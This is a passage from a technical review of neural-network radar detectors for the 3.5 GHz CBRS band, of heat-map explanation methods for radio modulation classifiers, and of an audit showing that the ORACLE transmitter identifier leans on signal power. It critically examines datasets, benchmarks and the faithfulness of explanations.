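| Inception-v1 (a large photograph network) | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| Energy detector timed to the antenna's sweeps | 0.884 | 0.899 |
| Plain energy detector | 0.854 | 0.852 |
| ResNet-50 (a large photograph network) | 0.622 | 0.623 |
| VGG-16 (a large photograph network) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The best methods clearly beat the energy detectors, but two well-known image-recognition networks did much worse, and one of them learned nothing. The differences among the top three methods are not statistically significant, and one of the three is a support vector machine, not a neural network.

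The team had no record of where the ships were or which frequencies they used. One researcher labeled 4,491 spectrograms by eye, and the team used those labels for both training and testing. The team was confident in the labels but called them "unverified". A score of 0.997 therefore measures agreement with one person's reading of the spectrograms. A network would score lower if it detected a faint radar the labeler had missed, and higher if it repeated the labeler's habitual mistakes.

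The scores are probably also a little too high because the team trained the three-layer network 100 times, each from different random starting values, and kept the run that did best on the test recordings. They had too few recordings to set aside a separate group for choosing a run. The 100 runs scored close together, so the effect on this network is likely small. A bigger limitation is that the test recordings came from the same two sites and the same months as the training recordings.

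### Which cue the best network could use

Anyone looking at these spectrograms would recognize the SPN-43 by its regular dots, but the three-layer network loses most of that pattern in its first step, which averages the spectrogram over blocks of ten time steps, or 4.55 seconds. The antenna turns every 3.85 seconds, so each block contains one or two dots, and the column of dots blurs into a nearly continuous line. Because an average doesn't depend on order, shuffling the ten time steps within every block would destroy the dots' regular spacing but leave the network's output exactly the same.

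The support vector machine's result also suggests that rhythm matters little. The method multiplies each of the 6,164 power values in a channel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Since a sweep can begin at any moment, fixed weights cannot follow the rhythm, yet the method scored 0.991. An engineer could also plot the weights like a spectrogram to see which frequencies count as evidence for or against a radar.

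A more likely cue is a narrow line of extra power in the middle of the channel. SPN-43 carriers usually sit near multiples of 10 MHz, and the team centered every channel on such a multiple, so the radar would nearly always have been in the middle. A network that relied on this position could miss a radar that transmits off-center. The energy detectors also rely on it, but engineers chose and documented that rule. Lees and colleagues did not test whether the network depends on the radar's position.

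One of the network's mistakes fits this guess. In a spectrogram with weak spillage and no SPN-43, the network reported the radar in several channels, while the energy detector correctly reported none. The spillage was stronger at some frequencies than at others, possibly because of echoes. Averaged over time, a band of stronger spillage could look much like a radar's line. In another spectrogram, which had strong spillage, the energy detector raised a false alarm in every channel and the network raised none.

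To estimate how often ships used the band, the team set the network's threshold so that 1 percent of empty channels gave a false alarm. At that setting, the network detected 97 percent of the radars. The band has eleven channels, so if the errors were independent, about one minute in ten would contain a false alarm. The false alarm rate on a real coast could well be lower, because the team had deliberately filled half the test set with the second radar's emissions.

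### Later detectors and stronger interference

Later teams report detection at a stated signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR). SINR is the radar's peak power per megahertz divided by the average power per megahertz of everything else. The certification test with noise corresponds to an SINR of 20 dB.

*DeepRadar* (2021) reaches 99 percent at that level. *Finding Waldo in the CBRS Band* (Soltani, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2022) trained YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects in photographs, to do the same for signals in spectrograms. Sarkar (2023), who had worked on DeepRadar, paired YOLO with a second network that reads a wavelet transform, another picture of how a signal's power varies over time and frequency.

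Reus-Muns, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2023), in *SenseORAN*, proposed moving the detector from coastal sensors into the phone network's base stations. They transmitted radar pulses and LTE signals over the air, recorded them, and combined seven spectrograms for each decision. Khan, Kulhandjian and Roy (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band*, used signals as weak as −5 dB, where the average interference is about three times as strong as the radar's peak. They built separate detectors for spectrograms and IQ samples. *PERFECT* simulates five coastal sensors that share most of their neural network's internal numbers but none of their recordings.

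| Detector | Input | Radar signals | Share of radars detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepRadar* | Spectrogram | Various test signals | 99% at 20 dB |
| Soltani and colleagues | Spectrogram | Simulated, one waveform | 100% at 17 dB and above |
| Sarkar | Spectrogram and wavelet transform | Simulated, five types | 100% at 16 dB and above |
| Reus-Muns and colleagues | Seven spectrograms | One type, sent over the air | 100% at 12 dB and above |
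| Khan and colleagues | Spectrogram | Simulated, six waveforms | 99.5% at −5 dB |
| Khan and colleagues | IQ samples | Simulated, six waveforms | 91.2% at −5 dB |
| *PERFECT* | Spectrogram | Simulated, two types | 99% at 20 dB and above |

The table's results, which run from 20 dB to −5 dB, can't be read as steady progress because the teams were detecting different things. Khan and colleagues simulated radars that send either 100 to 200 pulses a second or 20,000 to 30,000. The certification families run from 300 to 3,000 pulses a second, so none of the six simulated waveforms could appear in the government's test. The network in *PERFECT* reports a radar only when a commercial signal overlaps with it, and a radar on its own counts as a "no".

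The number of test signals matters too. Khan and colleagues had 1,512 signals at each SINR and list a 15 percent test share for the spectrogram detector, or about 227 signals. Even a perfect score on 227 trials would establish only that the true rate is at least 98.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

False alarms get less attention than misses, as they do in the certification test. Soltani and colleagues counted ten false radar detections in a test set of roughly 260 scenes of 20 milliseconds each, or about five seconds of radio time. A working sensor could suppress many of them by waiting for a second detection. Khan and colleagues list zero false positives, but also a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 99.5 percent at −5 dB. These figures can't both be right, because any precision below 100 percent means some alarms were false.

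### Training and testing on the same generator

The spectrograms from San Diego and Virginia Beach are marked "For Official Use Only", so other teams can't download them. NIST instead published a program that generates simulated radar signals. Two of the program's radar types have the same pulse widths as the two plain families in the certification test. Soltani and colleagues used the program to make their radar signals, as did *PERFECT*, and Sarkar trained and tested on a dataset that NIST simulated.

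NIST also offers networks already trained on simulated waveforms, in *Baseline Deep Learning Detectors for Radar Detection*. Caromi, Lackpour and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning for Radar Signal Detection in the 3.5 GHz CBRS Band*, tested such detectors on simulated and experimental data and found that all of them exceeded the requirements for coastal sensors. NIST is creating waveforms, some simulated and some from radar measurements, that industry and the regulator can use to test and certify sensors.

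So the training signals, the researchers' test signals and perhaps the certification signals can all come from a single description of radar. A high score then doesn't show whether the network would detect a radar that differs from that description. The same problem arises when a company trains on the certification test's own program.

The clearest example is the data from Soltani and colleagues, in which every radar sends 20 pulses, each 0.5 microseconds long, at 1,010 pulses a second. That is one of the 2,646 combinations that the certification test allows for short, plain pulses. The burst lasts almost 19 of the 20 milliseconds in a scene, so the pulses always form a line from top to bottom with the same spacing. A network could reach 100 percent by learning that one pattern. The experiment did not test whether it would also do well on the other 2,645 combinations.

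More varied simulations have their own regularities, which may include perfectly Gaussian noise or unnaturally clean edges on every pulse. Real pulses are less regular. Baduwal and Paudel cite a campaign that recorded more than 223,000 pulses near 3,570 MHz, with strengths that spanned over 40 dB and timing that was not always consistent.

I find the argument for the shared generator convincing for comparing two detectors in a laboratory, but much less so for a sensor on the coast, where the signals don't come from a generator. The argument is that the government's specification defines what a sensor has to detect, so a network that has learned the specification has learned what it needs to detect. Simulation also provides the correct answer for every example and lets engineers choose the SINR. Lees and colleagues had neither advantage with their recordings, so they planned to use synthetic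 data.

In a few experiments, performance depended on the signals used in training. In *PERFECT*, the five simulated sensors receive different mixtures of two radar types at different powers. A network trained at the third sensor had a recall (the share of true cases it reports) of 98 percent there and 59 percent at the fifth. Sharing most of the network among the sensors brought recall back to about 99 percent, but the experiment used only those two radar types and did not test an unfamiliar one. Sarkar's results likewise depended on which interfering signals the training data contained.

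Khan and colleagues also tested their networks on hardware, using radios placed one to eight feet apart in a laboratory, some sending radar pulses and some sending 5G. The spectrogram detector still scored 99.5 percent. A companion network that identifies the radar's waveform scored about 78 percent on the laboratory signals, compared with more than 99 percent on simulated ones at 0 dB and above. Detection therefore seems to transfer from simulation to hardware better than waveform identification does. But these pulses, like those of Reus-Muns and colleagues, came from laboratory transmitters rather than a ship.

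A more direct experiment would be to train a network only on the generator's signals and test it on the recordings from San Diego and Virginia Beach. NIST has both the generator and the recordings.

The question also matters outside research. In *Deepwave Digital Develops the First Deep Learning Spectrum Sensor*, Ferguson, Witkowski and colleagues describe a coastal sensor that uses a neural network and "has concluded certification testing". They work for the company that built it, and they expected Key Bridge Wireless to deploy it in 2020. Their article doesn't give a detection rate, describe the training data, or establish that the sensors Key Bridge operates today use the network.

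### Spectrograms or IQ samples

Most of these teams chose spectrograms for practical reasons. Lees and colleagues point out that the equipment is cheaper. Reus-Muns and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both see privacy or security risks in sharing IQ samples.

The choice of input also limits which cues a network can use. Because a spectrogram leaves out the phase, rotating every IQ sample by the same angle cannot change the detector's output. With an IQ network, an engineer has to test for that invariance or build it in. In the spectrograms of Lees and colleagues, each time step lasts 0.455 seconds and keeps only the strongest value from hundreds of pulse intervals, so no network could recover the pulse rate from them.

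Looking for the radar in a spectrogram helps least when the signal is weak, which is when engineers most need a good detector. In one diagram, Soltani and colleagues whitened the radar pulses by hand so that readers could see them.

YOLO's boxes are a more useful check. Soltani and colleagues divided the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover. The average for radar was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. *DeepRadar* misses less than 2 MHz on average when it estimates which frequencies the radar occupies. A network that puts its box in the right place is probably not reacting to the overall power in the scene, but engineers can't tell from the box whether the network used the pulse width, the pulse spacing or something else inside it.

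IQ samples preserve the phase and exact timing of each pulse. A plot of their amplitude shows a strong pulse but not a weak one under a 5G signal. An engineer would learn more by simulating pulses and varying only the pulse width or only the chirp until the detector stops responding. The same test works for a spectrogram detector if the engineer changes the signal before converting it to a spectrogram.

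Khan and colleagues found that their spectrogram detector did better than their IQ detector, especially on the laboratory signals, where the IQ detector found 88.2 percent of radars. They suggest that raw IQ samples lack the characteristics needed to separate the classes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the spectrogram comes from those same samples and adds no information. The spectrogram detector was also a vision transformer, which compares patches of a picture with one another, while the IQ detector was a simpler network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the input from the effect of the design.

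In the same paper, Khan and colleagues take a rare look inside these detectors using t-SNE, a method that reduces a network's many internal values to a few dimensions while keeping similar examples close together. In the plots, signals with and without radar form separate clusters for the spectrogram network and overlap for the IQ network. This adds little to the accuracy scores, because the clusters would separate just as cleanly if the network had recognized a quirk of the simulator. Apparently none of these teams has published a heat map or any other explanation of which part of the signal a detector's decision depends on.

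## Heat maps of modulation classifiers

Heat maps are easier to find for networks that classify a signal's modulation. Many are for networks trained on a public dataset, RadioML2016.10a, which contains 220,000 simulated signals, each 128 IQ samples long. It covers eleven modulation types, eight digital and three analog, at 20 signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to +18 dB. The simulator adds fading, a carrier frequency offset and a small error in the sampling rate.

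In an early study, *Visualizing Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classifier*, Huang and colleagues (2020) used the cleaner half of the dataset, 110,000 signals from 0 to 18 dB. They trained a plain convolutional network, a ResNet and an LSTM. A ResNet is a deeper convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads the samples in order and updates a memory as it goes. At 18 dB, the three networks classified 86, 92 and 92 percent of signals correctly, respectively.

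The team scored the importance of each sample in a signal. They used different methods for the convolutional networks and the LSTM, and the difference matters a great deal.

### Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on the last convolutional layer. Let A(k, i) be the output of filter k at position i along the signal, and let y be the network's score for the modulation in question, say QPSK. Grad-CAM first gives every filter a weight:

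w(k) = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂A(k, i)

Z is the number of positions. The derivative is the amount by which the QPSK score would rise if that output rose slightly, so w(k) is the filter's average influence on the score. The map then combines the filters at each position:

map(i) = max(0, Σₖ w(k) A(k, i))

Suppose two filters have weights of 0.5 and −0.3. Where their outputs are 4 and 2, the weighted sum is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the map is bright. Where the outputs are 0 and 5, the sum is −1.5, which the formula replaces with zero. The map therefore shows only the evidence for QPSK, not the evidence against it. If the last layer has fewer than 128 positions, the software stretches the map to fit the signal.

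### A mask for the recurrent network

An LSTM has no convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM doesn't apply to it. Huang and colleagues instead had a computer search for a mask, a list of 128 numbers m(t) between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps a sample, and a value of 0 replaces it with something uninformative, such as zero. In its usual form, the search minimizes this sum:

P(masked signal) + λ₁ Σ (1 − m(t)) + λ₂ Σ |m(t+1) − m(t)|

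P is the network's probability for the modulation it originally predicted, so making P small means removing the evidence for that label. The second term adds a penalty of λ₁ for every deleted sample, so the mask deletes only samples whose removal lowers P by more than the penalty. The third term penalizes abrupt changes in the mask, which favors deleting continuous stretches over scattered samples. The heat map marks the deleted samples as important.

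An engineer has to choose the two penalty weights, λ₁ and λ₂, before the search starts, and both affect the heat map. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so the mask can delete at most 20 of the 128 samples if λ₁ is 0.05, and at most 100 if λ₁ is 0.01. A large λ₂ produces broad blocks, and a small one produces specks.

### Points and transitions

Engineers often plot IQ samples on a constellation diagram, with I on one axis and Q on the other. The constellation points are the agreed positions for the symbols.

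The bright samples in the convolutional network's maps lay mostly on the transitions between constellation points, while those in the LSTM's maps lay on the points themselves. Huang and colleagues describe the LSTM's features as similar to human experts' knowledge, and an engineer identifying QPSK by hand would indeed look for four clusters.

They also found that the marked features depend heavily on the data a signal carries, and that a short window may lead to a wrong label. This fits the confusion between 8PSK and QPSK that O'Shea and colleagues had reported, although the exact coincidence they described is rare. Eight random 8PSK symbols have a 1 in 128 chance of using only four positions a quarter turn apart, and sixteen have a chance of about 1 in 33,000. Most of the errors must therefore come from noisy windows that nearly fit QPSK. An engineer could confirm the effect of window length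 without a heat map, by measuring accuracy on longer windows.

### The networks or the methods?

If two designs identified the same modulations from different evidence, an engineer could run both and treat a disagreement as a warning. But each design had its own explanation method, and the methods alone could have produced the apparent difference in evidence.

The Grad-CAM formula multiplies each filter's weight by its output, so the map tends to be bright wherever the filters are active. Filters that respond to change are most active at transitions. O'Shea and colleagues found edge and gradient detectors in the first layer of their network, so such filters are likely here too. Even if the map is bright at transitions, the classifier's decision might depend on where the signal settles between them.

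Grad-CAM also locates features only coarsely in time. If a symbol lasts eight samples, as in the data of O'Shea and colleagues, the middle of a transition is only four samples from a constellation point. A highlight could shift by that much if the network's filters trim the ends of the signal and the heat map is then stretched back to the original length.

The mask has the opposite tendency if it replaces samples with zero. Zero is the center of the constellation diagram, and a BPSK signal passes through it when moving between its two points. Zeroing a sample in mid-transition therefore hardly changes it, while zeroing a sample at a constellation point changes it the most. Such a mask would tend to mark the constellation points whichever network it was applied to.

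The natural check is to explain both networks with the same method. Huang and colleagues tried the mask on the ResNet, but the search did not converge on a stable answer. Methods that use only gradients with respect to the input would work on both designs. For LSTM classifiers, Xiao and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank signal to the real one. This comparison would be fairer but still imperfect, because the method multiplies the total by the distance between the real sample and the blank one, which again gives an advantage to samples far from zero.

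Huang and colleagues chose the penalty weights, and the threshold for counting a sample as marked, partly by how physically sensible the pictures looked. Marks in meaningful places are therefore only weak evidence about what the network has learned. They are still some evidence, because a network that relied on nonsense might have produced a senseless picture at every setting.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a sensible-looking heat map can be misleading. They compared heat maps of photographs with the output of an edge detector, a simple formula that finds outlines without access to the network. Some of the heat maps closely resembled that output.

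An equally simple formula for radio signals is the distance between one sample and the next, |x(t+1) − x(t)|, which is large during a transition and small near a constellation point. Without using a neural network, marking the large values would give a picture much like the convolutional network's maps, and marking the small values would give one much like the LSTM's. Until someone shows that the published maps contain more than this, I don't think we can conclude from them that the two networks use different evidence.

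### LIME and SHAP

Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, don't require knowledge of a network's architecture, so engineers can use them on both convolutional networks and LSTMs.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of a signal, each with some segments replaced, and records the network's output for every copy. It then fits a linear formula to these outputs:

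g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if a copy keeps segment i and 0 if it doesn't. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weights wᵢ are the importance scores, and they describe the network only near that one signal.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member receives the average amount that their joining adds to the earnings, across all possible joining orders. In a signal classifier, the members are the signal's samples or segments, and the earnings are the network's probability for a label.

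Suppose a signal has two segments, A and B. The network gives QPSK a probability of 0.09 with neither segment, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone, and 0.90 with both. Adding A first raises the probability by 0.21, and adding A second raises it by 0.70, so A's score is the average, 0.455. The same calculation gives B a score of 0.355. The two scores add up to 0.81, which is the rise from 0.09 to 0.90.

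*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) writes a modulation classifier's output as this kind of sum, as part of a defense against deliberate disturbances. It assumes that without an attack, every sample generally contributes positively to the correct label. That is hard to accept for a noisy signal, because if noise pushes a QPSK sample toward a position that only 8PSK uses, the sample should count against QPSK.

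An exact SHAP calculation for 128 samples would need every subset of them, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in all, so engineers group the samples and approximate. The samples left out of a subset still need values, which SHAP usually takes from other signals in the dataset. But splicing part of one radio signal into another can create a sudden phase jump that no transmitter would produce. The network then has to classify a signal unlike anything in its training data.

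The deeper problem is that these methods divide credit among the parts of a signal, while modulation depends on how the parts relate to each other. In the example, segments A and B together raise the probability by 0.81, but separately they raise it by only 0.21 and 0.11. The other 0.49 appears only when both are present. SHAP splits it equally between them, and the map doesn't show that it was shared. Researchers have begun calculating such interactions for modulation classifiers, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of segments.

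A classifier that only calculates the cumulant C42 would produce a flat SHAP heat map for a noise-free BPSK signal with one sample per symbol. Every sample contributes the same amount to the formula, so SHAP gives all of them the same score. The heat map would be perfectly faithful to the classifier, but an engineer could not learn anything about C42 from it.

For the same reason, a map over time can't reveal some of the shortcuts that worry engineers most. A frequency offset rotates the whole signal and extra power amplifies all of it, so neither has a location for the map to mark. *CS-SHAP* (2025), which explains networks that diagnose machine faults from signals, suggests an alternative. It assigns scores to parts of the cyclic spectrum, which describes how a signal's patterns repeat, instead of to moments in time. Radio engineers already use such cyclostationary features, so they would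 recognize the quantities being scored.

### Later studies of radio classifiers

In *Toward Learning Model-Agnostic Explanations for Deep Learning-Based Signal Modulation Classifiers*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea behind LIME to radio. Their method, MASE, divides a signal into subsequences and creates altered copies that resemble the signals in the dataset, which addresses the problem of unnatural splices. It then fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs. The researchers plotted the important samples on a constellation diagram.

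MASE was tested on four classifiers and two datasets, and its explanations were measured rather than only shown as pictures. Compared with two existing methods, it was 44.7 percent better in faithfulness and 30.6 percent better in robustness, and its sensitivity was 44.1 percent lower. Because these gains are relative, they do not establish that MASE's explanations are good enough to rely on. If the other two methods are poor, MASE could still be wrong about much of what the network does.

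Duggal, Gaikwad and Sinha (2023), in *Dependable modulation classifier explainer with measurable explainability*, also scored their explanations numerically. They generated signals in five modulations at 0 to 10 dB, drew each signal as a constellation diagram, and trained a convolutional network on the images, which reached 74.6 percent accuracy. They explained the network's decisions with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, and scored each heat map from 0 to 1 by how close the highlighted points lay to the ideal constellation points. The table gives the average scores for ten correctly classified and ten misclassified examples of each modulation (4PSK is another name for QPSK).

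| Modulation | SNR, correct examples | Map score, correct | SNR, misclassified examples | Map score, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4PSK | 10 dB | 0.74 | 1 dB | 0.34 |
| 8PSK | 10 dB | 0.61 | 3 dB | 0.26 |
| 8QAM | 10 dB | 0.68 | 3 dB | 0.19 |
| 16QAM | 10 dB | 0.54 | 3 dB | 0.17 |
| 64QAM | 10 dB | 0.52 | 5 dB | 0.11 |

Duggal and colleagues take the higher scores for correct decisions as support for the explanations. But the correct examples are all at 10 dB, while the misclassified ones are at 1 to 5 dB. Noise moves a sample away from its ideal point by about 0.32 times the signal's amplitude at 10 dB and 0.71 times at 3 dB, so even randomly chosen points would lie closer to the ideal positions in the correct examples. A fair comparison would use correct and misclassified signals at the same SNR.

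Even then, the score would measure how closely a map matches an engineer's expectations. If a network relied on how widely the samples scatter, a faithful map would highlight samples far from the ideal points and get a lower score than an unfaithful map that always highlighted the ideal points.

More recent work has used heat maps more modestly. In *Explainable Deep Kernel Learning for Interpretable Automatic Modulation Classification*, Mosquera-Trujillo, Lugo-Rojas and colleagues (2025) built a small classifier with accuracy on RadioML2016.10a statistically comparable to much larger networks. One of its layers passes the filtered signal through sines and cosines. They examined this layer's contribution with Grad-CAM++ and concluded that it is pivotal. They acknowledge that gradient-based maps can mislead and describe their own as "first-level interpretability", chosen because it requires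 little computation.

In *Explainable AI for Spectrum Sensing* (Magotra, Perera and colleagues, 2025), the explanation comes from a change to the network instead of a heat map. The researchers replaced a layer near the end of a classifier with one that calculates the cosine of the angle between the incoming signal's feature vector and a stored vector for each modulation. An engineer can see that a signal was closer to QPSK than to 8PSK, and by how much, without the vectors' magnitudes affecting the result. But earlier layers still produce the features, and the comparison doesn't explain what those features measure.

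The 2026 survey by Xiao and colleagues contains few new results on modulation. It mostly matches methods to designs, pairing Grad-CAM with classifiers that read images, gradient methods with LSTMs, and SHAP with symbols, short windows or tiles of a spectrogram. The survey says that most existing work applies methods designed for pictures or text directly to wireless signals. It recommends that engineers check that an explanation stays stable when the noise or the channel changes, and that it agrees with the parts of a signal known to carry the modulation. The second check needs care because Duggal and colleagues also measured agreement with what engineers already know.

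### Deleting the marked samples

Researchers have turned the masking check that Xiao and colleagues describe into two scores. *Less is More* (2025) defines the deletion score as the area under the curve of the model's output as more and more of the top-ranked inputs are replaced with a baseline value. A low area is good because it means the map ranked the evidence near the top. The insertion score starts from a blank input and adds the top-ranked parts back, so a high area is good.

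Suppose a network gives QPSK a probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.30 after an engineer deletes the 32 top-ranked samples, falls to 0.10 after 64, and stays at 0.09 from 96 onward. The area under this deletion curve is about 0.25, with the whole signal counted as a length of 1. If deleting samples in random order gives 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.09 at the same intervals, the area is about 0.45. The map has then identified samples that matter more than average, which the engineer could not tell from the 0.25 alone.

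*Learn to Rank* (2026) also tests maps by removing the lowest-ranked regions first and tracking accuracy across a set of images. If a map is faithful, accuracy should stay high until many regions have been removed.

These tests also have problems. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that deletion and insertion can give contradictory results, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* (2024) gives two reasons why faithfulness is hard to measure. There are no correct answers to compare a map with, because knowing them would require already understanding the network. There is also no neutral way to delete part of an input.

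The second problem is severe in radio. Setting samples to zero lowers the signal's power and creates gaps, as if the transmitter had switched off. Replacing them with noise instead lowers the SNR. In either case, the network's confidence might fall because the signal has become unusual, even if the deleted samples were unimportant.

Deletion would also be an unfair way to compare the two methods that Huang and colleagues used, because it should favor the mask search over Grad-CAM. The mask search minimizes the network's probability after deletion, which is almost exactly what the deletion score measures. An engineer could reduce this bias by building the mask with one replacement value and testing it with another.

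Engineers who generate their own signals can partly solve the problem of not knowing which samples a correct heat map should mark. They could add a brief tone to samples 40 to 52 of every signal in one class and make the classes identical in every other way. A network could then tell the classes apart only by the tone, so a faithful map would have to mark those samples. A map that did so would show that the method can find a cue with a definite location, but the method might still fail to explain a cue spread across the whole signal.

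### Randomizing the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of heat maps that leave the input unchanged. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heat maps should change. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

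Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces a score back to the input, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. Their maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled. A person judging by eye could have mistaken that map for a real explanation.

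*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that two versions of SHAP also respond to randomized weights, although their response depends on how one chooses the random numbers. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) applied the test to time series, which resemble radio signals more than photographs do. It randomizes one layer after another and measures how similar each new map is to the original. It also cites later work showing that the result depends on the data, so this test alone isn't enough for engineers to choose a method.

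Passing the randomization test rules out only the worst failure. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation should satisfy. A method can respond to every change in a network and still describe the network incorrectly. Grad-CAM passed the test on photographs, which gives some reassurance about the convolutional maps of Huang and colleagues but doesn't settle whether the transitions matter.

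Few radio studies have run either kind of test. Tian and colleagues measured faithfulness, and some studies of interactions mask parts of a spectrogram and record the drop in the network's score. Nobody seems to have published the weight-randomization test for a modulation classifier, although it would take little work because the networks are small, the dataset is public, and the test needs no new signals.

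### Heat maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of heat maps can reply that a map doesn't have to prove anything to be useful, because it can suggest what to test next. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) makes this argument about networks that play video games. In Breakout, players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and skilled ones open a tunnel through it. A heat map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel to the other side of the wall, the bright area didn't follow it in the same way.

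They also surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about a network's behavior that relied on heat maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. They propose making each claim falsifiable, then testing it by changing the game itself instead of individual pixels. The claim has to name what is bright on the map, what the network has supposedly learned, and what behavior should follow.

I think the maps from Huang and colleagues are best used to make a testable prediction. The maps are bright at transitions. If this means the convolutional network has learned the paths between constellation points, its accuracy should fall when the paths change and the points stay the same. The LSTM should be less affected.

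An experimenter can change the paths by altering the transmitter's pulse-shaping filter, which determines how the signal moves from one symbol to the next. But that also changes the signal's bandwidth, so a network that relied on bandwidth would respond too. Atrey and colleagues call this kind of change "fat-hand" because it alters more than the experimenter intended.

Changing the message would be gentler. In QPSK, a jump to the opposite point passes through the center of the diagram. A message without such jumps still uses all four points, and any QPSK transmitter could send it. Each random symbol has a three in four chance of avoiding the jump, so about 1.3 percent of sixteen-symbol windows contain none. If the windows in RadioML2016.10a are that long, about 130 of its 10,000 QPSK signals from 0 to 18 dB already have no such jumps, and an engineer could compare the two networks' accuracy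 on them. These signals would have a slightly narrower spectrum than the rest, so if accuracy dropped, the engineer would also need to test ordinary QPSK signals filtered to the same width.

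## An audit that found a transmitter identifier relying on signal power

In *Building Trust in IQ-Based RF Deep Learning Models for Wireless Applications*, Trudeau and Chowdhury (2025) used heat maps to choose an experiment on ORACLE, a network that distinguishes between radios of the same model. They found that ORACLE could classify pure noise as one of the radios if the noise was set to the right strength.

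Their test program, AURA (Augmented Input Resilience Analysis), takes a trained network and its original test signals, distorts the signals as a real channel might, and compares the outputs. Chowdhury also helped design ORACLE, so the group is partly auditing its own work.

### What ORACLE was meant to learn

*No Radio Left Behind* (Sankhe, Belgiovine and colleagues, 2019) describes the version of ORACLE that the audit examined. The network takes slices of 128 IQ samples, each lasting 25.6 microseconds at 5 million samples a second. Eight convolutional layers and two fully connected layers turn each slice into a score for each radio.

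The designers wanted the network to recognize hardware imperfections, and they studied two closely. DC offset is a leak inside the transmitter that adds a constant to every sample. IQ imbalance is a mismatch in the gain or phase of the transmitter's I and Q branches. Its effect is

s′ = μs + νs*

Here s is the sample the radio should have sent, s* is the same sample with the sign of Q reversed, and μ and ν are constants set by the hardware. In a perfect radio, μ is 1 and ν is 0. A real radio adds a faint mirrored copy to the signal, and the strength of that copy differs from radio to radio.

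Sankhe and colleagues chose not to rely on signal strength, because it changes when a radio moves or its surroundings change. But their training procedure did not prevent the network from using it. They recorded sixteen radios one at a time, from the same position in a wide empty room, and fed the raw samples to the network. It identified 98.6 percent of slices correctly. At a different location, accuracy was 87.13 percent, and the radios the network confused tended to have similar channel gains, meaning that the path to the receiver had weakened their signals by similar amounts. Sankhe and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the channel had become "a discriminating factor", which already suggested that the network might be relying on received power.

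### Six ways to distort a signal

For the audit, Trudeau and Chowdhury randomly chose 1,000 slices from each of the first six radios. The network's accuracy on these slices was 99.7 percent. The researchers then distorted the slices without retraining the network.

| Test | Change to each slice | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise replacement | Gaussian noise in place of the signal, at the signals' average power | Large drop |
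| Lower SNR | Added noise that cuts the SNR by 10 to 50 dB | Drop that grows with the noise |
| Path loss | Weakening to imitate distances of up to 10 meters | Large drop |
| Frequency shift | Up to 500 Hz in either direction | Little |
| Phase rotation | Any fixed angle | Little |
| IQ imbalance | Gain factor of 1.02 and a 3 degree phase error | Little |

The frequency test adds little to the phase test, because a 500 Hz shift rotates the samples by less than 5 degrees over 25.6 microseconds. The shift is also small relative to ORACLE's 2.45 GHz carrier frequency, at about 0.2 parts per million.

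Trudeau and Chowdhury take the IQ imbalance result as support for the designers' belief that the network had learned imbalance. They argue that it tolerates slight changes but loses accuracy once severe ones hide the differences between radios. But a network that didn't use imbalance would also tolerate slight changes, and severe enough distortion will reduce almost any network's accuracy. By the standard formula, the imbalance in the table produces a mirrored copy about 31 dB weaker than the signal, or less than a thousandth of its power. A better test would give one radio another radio's imbalance and check whether the network labeled it as the other radio.

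A drop in accuracy isn't a fault in the noise replacement test. AURA counts an answer as correct if the network still identifies the original radio, and there is no reason to expect that when the slice contains only noise.

The path loss test is the most informative because it is the only one that rescales real signals. It multiplies every sample by 1/d², where d is the distance in meters. Power scales with the square of amplitude, so at 5 meters the test cuts power to 1/625 of its value at one meter. This is much harsher than real path loss, which would cut it to 1/25 in open air. However, the test shrinks the recorded noise along with the signal, so the SNR stays the same and noise can't explain the drop in accuracy.

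Even so, a drop doesn't show that the network tells radios apart by their power. Each layer typically adds a constant to its results, and if a slice is faint enough, these constants outweigh it. The network would then give nearly the same answer for every faint slice, even if it had learned only hardware imperfections.

Trudeau and Chowdhury noticed that the distortions that hurt the network's performance all changed the signal's level. Even the SNR test did, because adding noise adds power. If a slice starts at an SNR of 30 dB, adding enough noise to cut the SNR by 50 dB makes the total power about 100 times as high. They suspected that the network was using signal level as a shortcut, and they used heat maps to investigate.

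### Score-CAM, in time and in frequency

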